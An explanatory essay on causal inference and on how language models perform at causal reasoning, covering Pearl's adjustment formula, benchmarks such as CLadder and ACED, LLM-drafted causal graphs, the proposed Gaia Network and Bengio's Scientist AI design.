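The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from region to programme, from region to employment, and from programme to employment. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only allows for one. This graph has no arrow from programme to region, so anyone using it assumes that the programme doesn't lead people to move.

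Region is a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause (taking part in the programme) and the outcome (employment). It would make employment differ between participants and non-participants even if the programme had no effect.

The do-operator represents an action. To calculate the effect of do(*x*), an analyst replaces the equation for *X* with *X* = *x* and leaves the other equations alone. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the outcome among people who happen to have the value *x*. For participants, it is 74%. *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of the outcome if everyone had the value *x*, wherever they lived.

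Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels. Association questions concern what one observation indicates about another, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss. Intervention questions concern the effect of an action, such as doubling a price. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known, such as what Joe would earn now if he had finished college. Without further assumptions, data from one level can't answer questions from a higher level, no matter how much of it there is.

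### The adjustment formula

If the right variables have been measured, an analyst can calculate the effect of an action without an experiment:

*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*)

The formula takes the probability of the outcome within each group *z*, then averages these probabilities, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. Each region has half of the 2,000 people, so employment would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% if everyone took part and 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 45% = 60% if nobody did, an effect of 5 percentage points. The report's comparison is wrong because it weights the regions 80 to 20 for participants and 20 to 80 for the others.

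*Z* can be one variable or several. The formula holds if *Z* meets Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two conditions:

- No variable in *Z* is a direct or indirect effect of *X*.
- *Z* blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between *X* and *Y* that has an arrow pointing into *X*.

Blocking a path usually means including a variable that lies on it, as region does here. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A collider blocks its path as long as neither it nor any of its effects is in *Z*, and including it can open the path. Suppose someone tosses two coins and reports that at least one came up tails. The coins don't affect each other, but anyone who hears the report and learns that one coin is heads knows that the other is tails.

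In the job programme, a follow-up survey could introduce a collider. If participants and people with jobs are both more likely to reply, an analysis of the replies could show a link between the programme and employment even if the programme had no effect. Pearl therefore warns against the common practice of adjusting for as many variables as possible.

The data must also include both participants and non-participants in every group. If nobody in the weaker region had joined, an analyst could not estimate the programme's effect there from the data.

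The back-door criterion is sufficient but not necessary for valid adjustment. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) points out that the adjustment formula also works for some sets of variables that fail the criterion. Where no adjustment works, an analyst can sometimes calculate the effect in two steps, through a variable that lies between cause and outcome. In other cases the assumptions and data don't determine an answer, and Pearl's procedure reports failure based on a proof rather than a model's confidence.

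### The same table with a different graph

The answer of 5 points depends on the graph as well as the data. Suppose the programme pays for people to move to the stronger region, and the table records where they lived afterwards. The arrow then runs from programme to region. Moving is part of how the programme works, so adjusting for region would remove much of the benefit from the estimate. If nothing else affects both participation and employment, the raw gap of 23 points is the correct estimate of the programme's effect.

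The table is identical in both cases, so no statistical test on it can show which answer is right. Pearl makes this point about a graph of the same shape, in which gender affects both who takes a drug and who recovers. Because an arrow connects every pair of its three variables, the graph is compatible with any data on them. An analyst could settle the question for the job programme by finding out when people's addresses were recorded.

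An unmeasured confounder would also change the answer. Suppose that, within each region, the share of highly motivated people is 20 percentage points higher among participants, and that such people are 25 points more likely to find work with or without the programme. Motivation alone would then produce a gap of 0.2 × 25 = 5 points, so the programme would have no effect.

A reviewer can use a causal model to see which assumptions a conclusion needs, though the model doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is correct. The sentence "The programme therefore raised employment" leaves those assumptions out.

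### Reasoning about causes or repeating causal statements

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can do this kind of analysis itself. Pearl argued in 2019 that systems that learn only associations can't reason about new actions or explanations, and he later called large models "castles in the air".

A language model's training text differs from ordinary observational data because it contains causal statements and the results of experiments. Pearl acknowledges this in *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI* (Communications of the ACM), explaining that the models learn from texts written by people who already have causal models of the world.

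In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is because the training text contained the causal fact and repeating it was the best way to predict that text. For example, a researcher could discover that altitude affects temperature by analyzing measurements from many places, but a model can pick it up from Wikipedia. If so, the model would be a "causal parrot", whose causal answers are reliable only where the text it learned from is correct.

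Emre Kıcıman and colleagues published more encouraging results in 2023. Communications of the ACM reports that the models they studied gave correct causal arguments about 97% of the time on basic tasks and 86% on harder ones about events. Zečević and colleagues object that high accuracy on one well-known test, the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, doesn't demonstrate causal inference. A model gets only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, without the measurements, and has to choose which is the cause. Some of the 108 pairs are also odd. One consists of the week in which a measurement was taken and the protein content of cows' milk at that time.

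Their own tests gave mixed results. They asked 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them. GPT-3 reached 100% after seeing a few worked examples, though it may have been copying their pattern. GPT-4's score is also hard to interpret, because an early version of the questions was public before OpenAI trained it.

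The researchers also asked models about every pair of variables in six small systems with known causal graphs. GPT-4 was no better overall than GPT-3 at recovering the graphs, and rewording the question could change GPT-3's graph considerably.

The conjecture that language models only repeat causal claims from their training text is hard to prove, as Zečević and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can trace every correct answer to a sentence in that text. Repetition is also less of a problem for reports than the word "parrot" suggests, since a model that has only read that jobs are scarcer in some regions can still point out that region might be a confounder. Repetition fails when the answer isn't in any text, as with the reason for lower water bills in a small town, so the most informative tests use systems that nobody has written about.

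### Shortcuts in a popular test

CLadder, released in 2023, seems to do this. The program generates small causal systems, descriptions of them in words with the relevant probabilities, and yes-or-no questions about them. Recent reasoning models regularly score over 90%.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that these scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning. They generated 9,866 new questions and looked for shortcuts. For example, many questions give the probability of an outcome with and without some action, then ask whether the action would increase the outcome's probability. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question contains as many as seven numbers.

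A random forest, a simple classifier built from many decision trees, got 87% right using only surface features of the questions. Four open-weight language models that had probably not seen CLadder before scored between 52% and 64%, close to chance. They all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 example questions, and above 94% after 16,000.

The researchers then removed information that causal reasoning needs. Deleting the background conditions and the description of the graph lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting probabilities needed for the calculation lowered it further, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Trivial changes sometimes had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost never did after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

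The result for the missing graph is less serious than it looks, because someone who isn't told the graph may reasonably guess that the higher probability belongs to the more effective action. That person might still use the graph when it is available. Above-chance accuracy without the necessary numbers is stronger evidence that the questions reveal their answers.

Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. The frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. Surface patterns from CLadder can therefore carry over to another test, so the language models' low scores are harder to explain if they had learned the same patterns. The results are a reason to distrust CLadder as a measure of causal reasoning, but they don't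 show how the models answer its questions.

### Finding a cause by experiment

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can investigate a system instead of answering a question about it. Each task describes a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find a fix. A hidden causal model determines the results.

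The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assign each control's causal role at random, so an agent can't succeed by remembering what fertilizer usually does. To pass, it must recommend a fix that recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes.

GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. The table shows how often the three leading models found a working fix, whether or not their causal account was right, for six of the nine types of hidden structure.

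| Difficulty built into the system | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| A confounded variable looks like a cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
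| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The Opus figures come from 60 systems of each type, and the others from three runs on six systems, so small differences mean little. Averaged over all nine types, Astra found a working fix in about 53% of systems. So in roughly one in ten systems, it fixed the problem without explaining it correctly.

These results count against the strongest version of the parrot conjecture, because Astra often identified causes it could not have learned from any text. But this ability is limited. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. No model reliably handled cases with two independent causes, which are common in economics and public policy.

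Answering a causal question proved quite different from deciding what to investigate. In a companion test where each question already named the comparison to make, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 100% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%, although Gemini almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, answered only 62% correctly. A report writer usually has to choose the comparison as well as interpret it. Being able to interpret a comparison between Port Ellery and towns that have no plant doesn't help an agent that never thinks to make it.

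Models also have trouble with long chains of consequences. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models open-ended counterfactual questions. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so such scores reflect how coherent and complete an answer is, not whether it is true.

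### Drafting causal graphs from text

Even if language models are unreliable at causal analysis, they can read many documents and propose a causal graph for people to examine. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to news articles.

A model first lists the events in an article as variables with their possible values, and adds an arrow wherever the article states that one event caused another. For example, it would turn a sentence about travel restrictions reducing airlines' revenues into the variables "travel restrictions" and "airline revenues", with an arrow between them. It also suggests hidden factors that the article doesn't mention. A second model can merge the graphs from several articles.

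The system then uses the graph to answer "what if" questions in three steps. To estimate what revenues would have been without the restrictions, it infers the hidden factors from what actually happened, sets the restrictions to "none", and predicts new values for everything that depends on them. For each prediction, the model receives only the variable's direct causes, so irrelevant text is less likely to mislead it.

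Gendron and colleagues tested models on counterfactual questions from CLadder, where the true causal graph is known. The models made mistakes even when given the correct graph, and the errors came mainly from the prediction step. In one question, drinking coffee or an unobserved factor causes a high salary, and the model has to say whether someone would have a high salary if they drank coffee. The correct answer is yes, but to reach it the model has to follow the stated rule and ignore what it knows about coffee. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

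Real news has no known graph to compare with, so the system has the language model evaluate its own graphs. This can catch contradictions, but not an error the model makes both when drawing a graph and when evaluating it. The method also records what articles claim, whether or not it is true. It would probably draw an arrow from the desalination plant to cheaper water based on the Port Ellery paragraph, and leave out the subsidy unless another article mentioned it.

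*Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes a much larger system, DEMOCRITUS, which relies on a model's memory instead of supplied documents. A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, expands a topic into subtopics, writes causal questions about them, and answers them with short statements of the form "X causes Y". Software splits each statement into a cause, a relation and an effect, and links these into a graph. Another neural network then arranges the graph so that related concepts lie close together.

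The causal chain for the decline of the Indus Valley civilization runs from warming in the tropical Pacific to weaker monsoons, lower river discharge and poorer river trade. The system can also list rival explanations that a researcher might have overlooked, such as disease or a change in the river's course.

In one run, DEMOCRITUS turned 90,016 statements in nine fields into 57,390 relations among 54,514 concepts. This ratio of about one relation per concept suggests that the software often counted one concept as several when the wording differed. Some of the concepts are also long phrases that combine too many ideas to measure as a single variable, such as higher engagement "due to deeper audience investment and repeated exposure".

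Mahadevan acknowledges that the system doesn't estimate effect sizes and that nobody has yet validated its graphs against data or experiments. Mahadevan compares the system to a tool for reviewing literature, which is sensible, although a literature review would at least identify the publication behind each claim.

Causal statements are hard to merge because the result depends on how similar two labels must be to count as the same variable. In *From Language to Causality*, Marosi, Váradi and Antal asked Qwen 2.5 models for causal chains on 50 topics and combined them into graphs. Their software merges two labels if their similarity score exceeds 0.8. With a threshold above 0.9, "global warming" and "climate change" can remain separate, while below 0.7, "greenhouse gases" can merge with "climate change", which turns a cause and its effect into one variable.

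Language models also give contradictory answers about the direction of a causal arrow. To choose a direction, Marosi and colleagues score each one by adding the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the words of the effect. They keep the direction with the higher score, and a person reviews close scores. But this method favors short phrases. If each word fragment has a probability of 50%, an effect with two fragments gets 25% and one with six gets 1.6%, regardless of how well established either effect is.

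Adding up the scores of several statements causes a similar problem. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the rule, taken literally, counts each extra statement supporting an arrow as evidence against it. For example, three supporting statements that score −2 each add up to −6, so the rule favors a single opposing statement that scores −4.

Marosi and colleagues found that larger models produced graphs with more arrows. They measured only the size and complexity of the graphs, so their results don't show whether the additional arrows are correct.

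### Testing a draft against data

Data can sometimes show that a causal graph is wrong. A missing arrow can't be tested by itself, but the missing arrows together often imply that two variables should be unrelated once a third is held fixed.

Suppose a language model drafts a causal graph in which region affects employment only through participation in the programme, which is higher in the stronger region because it offers more places. If that were true, employment among participants would be the same in both regions. It is 80% in one and 50% in the other, so the draft is wrong. Adding an arrow from region to employment accounts for the difference, but every pair of variables is then connected, so we can't use the data to test the graph any further.

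A draft causal graph may fit the data and still be wrong, because different graphs can imply the same pattern. A chain from A to B to C implies that A and C are unrelated among cases with the same value of B. The reverse chain and a graph in which B causes both A and C imply the same thing. An analyst needs other information to choose among the three, such as which event came first.

These tests also require measurements of every variable involved, which rules out most of what DEMOCRITUS produces. The causes of a single historical event can't be tested this way at all.

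*CausalChat* (Zhang, Kota and colleagues, 2025) combines data, a language model and human judgment. Starting from a table of data, an algorithm adds and removes arrows between variables to find a graph that fits the data, and a statistical model estimates the strength of each link. The algorithm assumes that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, which is rarely quite true.

GPT-4 then helps look for what the table leaves out. For each pair of variables, the system prompts GPT-4 with ten questions about whether higher or lower values of one cause higher or lower values of the other. It runs each question ten times and keeps the most common rating on a scale of 1 to 4. It also prompts GPT-4 for possible confounders and variables that might lie between cause and effect. When asked whether poor access to healthy food causes violent crime, GPT-4 suggested socioeconomic status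 and residential segregation as strong confounders. An analyst decides what to add to the graph.

This is probably the most useful role for a language model in causal analysis. Overlooking a confounder can invalidate the whole conclusion, as with region in the job programme, while suggesting an irrelevant variable does little harm as long as someone checks that it isn't a collider or an effect of the supposed cause. Drafting may also save time. Kıcıman told Communications of the ACM that a similar approach had halved the time needed to design an analysis.

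The approach is riskier when the language model supplies numbers. Zhang and colleagues let users turn GPT-4's ratings into strengths for causal links that have no data. A rating of 4, meaning "highly significant", doesn't show whether a programme raises employment by 5 points or 23, but in the graph it looks much like an estimate from data.

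## Proposals to base reports on shared causal models

An analyst who draws a causal graph for a single report has to find or guess every number in it, and the graph may never be useful to anyone else. Several groups have proposed sharing causal models so that analysts can reuse each other's estimates and see where they came from. The most ambitious proposal is the Gaia Network, which its designers describe in *Gaia Network* as a "world-wide web of causal models".

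### From a maize trial to a shared estimate

Each node in the network would hold a probabilistic model of one part of the world, such as a farm, and a description of where its data come from. The model would have local variables, such as one field's yield in one season, and more general parameters, such as the average gain from a new strain of maize. Nodes would exchange estimates of the parameters but keep their raw data private.

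The designers' main example is a plant geneticist who has tested a new strain, using four fields over two seasons. On good soil, ordinary maize yielded 19 units on average and the new strain 38. On bad soil, the averages were 13.5 and 33.5. Each field grew only one kind of maize, so part of the gap could come from something else about the fields, such as drainage. With so little data, the geneticist would benefit from earlier studies, and the network would supply them as follows:

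1. The geneticist writes a model in which yield depends on the strain, the soil and the rainfall.
2. They link each parameter to an entry in a shared catalogue, which gives its exact definition.
3. Software fetches the estimates that other studies have published for that entry and pools them. The pooled estimate becomes the prior, which is what the model assumes before it sees the new data.
4. The model combines the prior with the trial results to get an updated estimate, the posterior.
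5. The geneticist publishes the posterior. Other studies that use the same parameter then update theirs, as do larger models that depend on it, such as a forecast of the world's food supply.

The following invented numbers show one such update. Suppose earlier studies put the average gain from a strain at 1.0 tonne per hectare, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new trial finds a gain of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.0. If the uncertainties follow normal distributions, each figure gets a weight of one divided by its squared uncertainty, which is 4 for the earlier studies and 1 for the trial. Then

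new estimate = (4 × 1.0 + 1 × 2.0) / (4 + 1) = 1.2

new standard deviation = 1/√(4 + 1) ≈ 0.45

The estimate moves only a fifth of the way towards the trial's result, because the trial is much less precise than the earlier studies.

Suppose a farm manager is deciding whether to plant the strain, and the extra seed costs as much as 0.6 tonnes of maize per hectare. The chance that the average gain covers this cost rises from 79% before the trial to 91% after it. But if the gain varies between farms with a standard deviation of 0.8, the total standard deviation for this farm is √(0.45² + 0.8²), or about 0.92, and the chance of covering the cost is only 74%. A report could therefore recommend the strain, with an expected net gain of 0.6 tonnes per hectare and about a one in four chance of a loss.

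In the designers' example, the manager runs a 30,000-hectare farm in the US Midwest and asks such questions through ordinary farm software. The software simulates combinations of seeds, products and farming practices. For each one, it estimates the next harvest and the risk of crop failure, along with long-term effects on the soil and on weeds' resistance to herbicides. A food company could run similar queries across all its suppliers to decide which investments would best protect it from droughts.

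For Port Ellery, a node that included the national water subsidy could use the subsidy's effect on bills in towns that have no plant. It would then estimate the plant's own effect as close to zero.

### Errors that sharing could spread

The designers' sample code contains two mistakes. It links the gain in yield to a catalogue entry for *percentage* improvement, but the model adds the gain to the ordinary yield as an amount. If the network returned 20, meaning 20%, the model would add 20 units and more than double the yield. The formula for yield also leaves out which strain the farmer planted, so, read literally, the model could never learn the strain's effect. These mistakes don't matter in an illustration, and anyone who reads code can find them, whereas facts stored in a language model's parameters are harder to inspect. But in a working network, a parameter with the wrong unit could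 affect every model that imports it.

Pooling can also count the same evidence twice. In the update above, the new estimate of 1.2 already includes the earlier studies. If software later combined it with the earlier studies' estimate of 1.0 as though the two were independent, the standard deviation would fall to 0.33, and the chance that the average gain covers the seed cost would rise from 91% to 94% without any new data. The designers describe the pooled estimate as a "sort of weighted average" and leave out the mathematics, so it isn't clear how they would prevent double counting.

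More data won't necessarily remove a bias either. The network would learn from farms' everyday choices as well as from experiments, and farms that try a new seed may already have better soil or managers. If the models don't adjust for this, data from ten thousand farms will produce a precise but wrong estimate of the seed's effect, like the comparison of the job programme's participants with everyone else.

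### Credit and trust

Each node would measure how much each contribution helped it by the reduction in free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between what a model infers and the information available to it. In a simple case like the maize trial, the fall in uncertainty is a reasonable approximation. The trial is then worth ln(0.5/0.447), or about 0.11, to a node that already had the earlier studies. A node with little prior information, and so a standard deviation of 2, would credit the same trial with about 0.80, seven times as much. The designers would convert these credits to a common scale so that a foundation could use them to award prizes to the most informative studies.

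This measure gives a confident result more credit than a cautious one, even if the confident one is false. A faked trial that claimed a standard error of 0.1 would get a credit of about 1.6. Free energy also goes up when a model fits new observations badly, so the faked trial should lose its credit once enough farms have measured their yields. This could take a long time for a parameter that hardly anyone measures.

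Each node would therefore choose how much weight to give each study. It could use the credit other nodes have given the study, a network of trusted contributors, or a model that rates the study's quality from its code, its data and its author's credentials. As a result, two nodes could get different pooled estimates of the same parameter. The designers expect nodes to agree more over time because the network keeps every contribution, so bad studies can add noise but can't erase good ones, and a node that discovers that a study is bad can later give it less weight. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and it depends on someone discovering that the study is bad.

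### Objections and the prototype

One critic could not think of anyone, real or hypothetical, whose problem the network would solve, because people can already build the farm software and the other tools without it. The designers agreed that a network with few models would offer little or no advantage. One of them expects companies to build separate models first and adopt a common format only when connecting them becomes valuable.

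They also gave a real example from their own company, which makes software for farms and conservation projects. These projects need to convince donors and carbon-credit buyers that they have done what they say. A buyer may ask why the software assumed that a hectare stored a certain amount of carbon, and closed systems can't give an answer that the buyer can check. This is a good reply for one industry, but it doesn't show that a historian or a market analyst would have the same need.

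Another critic thought the plan needed far too much coordination, because most scientists barely know Bayesian methods and would have to change how they work before the network was useful to them. The designers largely agreed. They gave it a low chance of overall success and said the network would need a lot of help from AI. However, they expected the first few users to be the hardest to persuade, and thought those users could benefit from the start by taking their parameters from published research. AI has become much better at writing code and mathematics since this exchange, so building the models should now be easier, though agreeing on definitions and persuading people to publish may not be.

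A third question was how to stop dishonest contributors. The designers replied that they had not yet developed mechanisms for detecting collusion or modelling trust, and called these "a research bet, not a 100% certainty". They also expect to need ordinary governance, such as rules about who owns data and models. Dishonest contributors are the most serious unsolved problem for factual reports, because a shared estimate is a much more attractive target for manipulation than a single web page.

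The designers built a prototype, Fangorn, in the first half of 2023, before they published the proposal. They used GPT-4 to help turn expert knowledge, scientific literature and field reports into a probabilistic model, then combined it with satellite data and reports from conservation projects in Colombia. Each node represented a piece of land, estimated its state and shared parameters with other nodes. The prototype had no credit system based on free energy and no trust models, and the team lacked the funding to make it ready for general use. They report that the pilot's users wanted more, which shows some demand but not that the estimates were accurate. It is unclear how much of the wider network anyone has built since.

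### Scientist AI: what people said and what is true

The Gaia designers present their network as a distributed version of Scientist AI, a system proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that would hold a single probabilistic model of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a version in which one part proposes theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to give the probability of an answer. The project's main purpose is to build AI that has no goals of its own, but its treatment of text is also relevant to factual reliability.

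An ordinary language model learns to predict text whether or not the text is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes first converting the training data into two kinds of records. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Almost everything else is a communication act, which records only that a source said something at a certain time. For example, if a Flat Earth Society web page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the record is that the society stated this in 2025.

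For each recorded claim, the system must also consider a separate statement that the claim is true. The data don't say which claims are true, so the system has to infer the probability of each such statement from how well it explains all the records together. The Flat Earth claim should get a probability close to zero because it conflicts with so many other records. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, sums this up in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as the difference between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true".

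The cost of the Port Ellery plant shows how this could work. Suppose the plant cost either €110 million or €80 million, and both seem equally likely at first. The table shows invented probabilities that each of two sources would make its statement.

| Statement | If the plant cost €110 million | If it cost €80 million |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's website gives €80 million | 30% | 90% |
| The town's accounts give €110 million | 95% | 5% |

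If the two sources are independent, the odds in favor of €110 million are (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.05), or about 6.3 to 1, a probability of 86%.

If five other websites copy the contractor's figure and the system treats them as independent sources, each one divides the odds of €110 million by three, and the probability of €110 million falls to about 2.5%. But if the system's causal model includes the copying, the five websites add no evidence and the probability stays at 86%. An ordinary language model trained on these seven pages would get six examples of €80 million and one of €110 million.

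The system can answer directly or use explanations. If it uses explanations, one component proposes statements that might matter, such as that the contractor left out the cost of the pipeline. The predictor then estimates how probable these statements are and averages its answer over them. The reader can see the explanations along with the final probability. LawZero's research overview describes this as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator.

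This would address two problems with current models, which have no explicit record of who said what and can't reliably tell repetition from confirmation. But Bengio and colleagues limit their proofs to how closely the system approaches the probabilities that follow from its data and starting assumptions, given enough computation. Those probabilities can be wrong if the data are poor. For an obscure fact with one source, the system may be unable to give a much more definite answer than "perhaps".

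Sorting the records correctly is also critical, because the system treats every factual observation as certainly true and no later evidence can lower its probability. Filing a fabricated measurement as an observation is therefore a worse mistake than filing it as a researcher's claim. Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors will occur and suggest checking data quality and using more caution in important uses. They also treat records as communication acts by default, which seems right but would leave most of history, politics and business with almost no direct observations. They assume that the system can still learn what "is true" means in these fields, and acknowledge that this needs testing.

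So far, Scientist AI is a design with mathematical arguments, and no test has shown that it makes fewer factual errors than a language model. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the sorting step but don't provide a finished algorithm. They would also train the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model, which is likely to be expensive. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that LawZero had not decided what its eventual product would be. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

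### A fixed graph behind a chatbot

In a much smaller design, experts draw a causal graph for one subject, software does the calculations, and a language model handles only the conversation with the user. This requires no network and no new kind of AI. In *Request for Comments*, the developer marvin-hansen proposes this design for DeepCausality, a software library for causal reasoning. It is meant to reduce costs and hallucinations and to let the system use live data.

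The suggested demonstration is a garden watering system. A user asks about water use, the software returns 5.7 liters, and the language model writes that the system used 5.7 liters last week. A database could do this lookup equally well. A causal graph would be useful for a question like how much water the garden would have needed in the shade. The proposal does not yet have a working demonstration.

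The job programme better illustrates what such a system could do. If the graph included region as a confounder, the software would return an effect of 5 percentage points every time, and the language model could give the misleading figure of 23 points only by misreporting the result. If a user asked about the effect on women and the graph had no variable for sex, the software could not return an estimate.

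The language model could still match a question to the wrong variable, as happened with DataGemma's statistics, or describe the result badly. The graph could also be wrong, in which case the system would give the same wrong answer every time. The design therefore suits an organization that asks similar questions many times and can afford to have experts maintain the graph, rather than someone writing one report on an unfamiliar subject.

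Work for Germany's development ministry shows how hard it can be to get that far. In summer 2024, the engineer Shrivastava helped design a system to answer policy officers' questions from project reports, for example before negotiations with partner countries. The reports had no common structure and no central database. Shrivastava describes 200 pages per report, 8 reports per project, 60 projects per program, 60 programs per theme, 8 themes per country and 60 countries. These figures imply nearly 14 million reports, so they are probably closer to maximums than averages, but the collection was clearly too large for anyone to read.

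Shrivastava tried 54 modifications of the system. Some stored the content as a graph of linked entities, and others had agents plan and reason over several steps. The entity graphs were not fixed causal graphs. They could record that a project belonged to a program and that its budget rose, but not whether a drought caused the rise. The stakeholders wanted insights that no report stated explicitly, and these often depend on such causes. Shrivastava's project is good evidence of demand for causal analysis across many documents, but it does not show that any of these designs can meet that demand.

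### Better processes built from language models

Some forecasting researchers expect larger gains from processes in which language models do most of the analysis. The models would choose questions, gather data, email experts, write calculations, make forecasts and present the results, while ordinary software coordinated the steps. The process could store its knowledge as a causal model, a database, a program or ten pages about how a region is likely to develop over the next decade.

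The main argument for this approach is that such processes are easier to test and improve than human ones. Researchers can run the same version 500 times, change one step and measure the difference. They can also judge each part by what it contributes. For example, a stored description of a region is useful if a model makes better forecasts with it.

Researchers could evaluate a whole process by comparing it with a standard one on the same questions. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A process that gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens, while one that gives it 50% scores 0.25. This comparison avoids much of the Gaia Network's coordination problem because nobody has to agree on a catalogue of parameters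 first.

But accurate forecasts don't guarantee correct causal conclusions. A process could correctly forecast how many of the job programme's next participants will find work and still be wrong about how much the programme helps them. Testing the causal claim would require scoring forecasts of what happens when places on the programme are given out at random.

Critics also doubt that these processes can produce options that nobody has tried. One critic gives the example of an agreement that a foreign government has failed to sign for two decades. A forecast puts the chance of success within a year at 10%, but a new ambassador then meets every member of parliament and gets it signed. Supporters reply that some inventions may be beyond these processes for a while, but that much routine strategic work is not. They also acknowledge that the software around the models is expensive to build and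 that a new model may make much of it unnecessary.

This approach has more evidence behind it than shared causal models do, although most of that evidence concerns single steps. Mathematica's *Trusting your LLM* describes a test in which models answered 35 descriptive and causal questions about data from a large US census survey, either by reasoning alone or by writing and running code on the real data. Access to data and code made them substantially more accurate, especially on descriptive questions, while results on causal questions varied considerably between models. This fits the uneven results from ACED, the test in which agents had to repair production systems.

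A process with good data and tools is therefore the more practical choice for someone writing a report today, but its causal conclusions still need an explicit list of assumptions that a person can check. The process could record them as a causal graph, with a source for each arrow and number, and save it for the next analyst. Enough saved graphs might give a shared network useful content before anyone had to join it.
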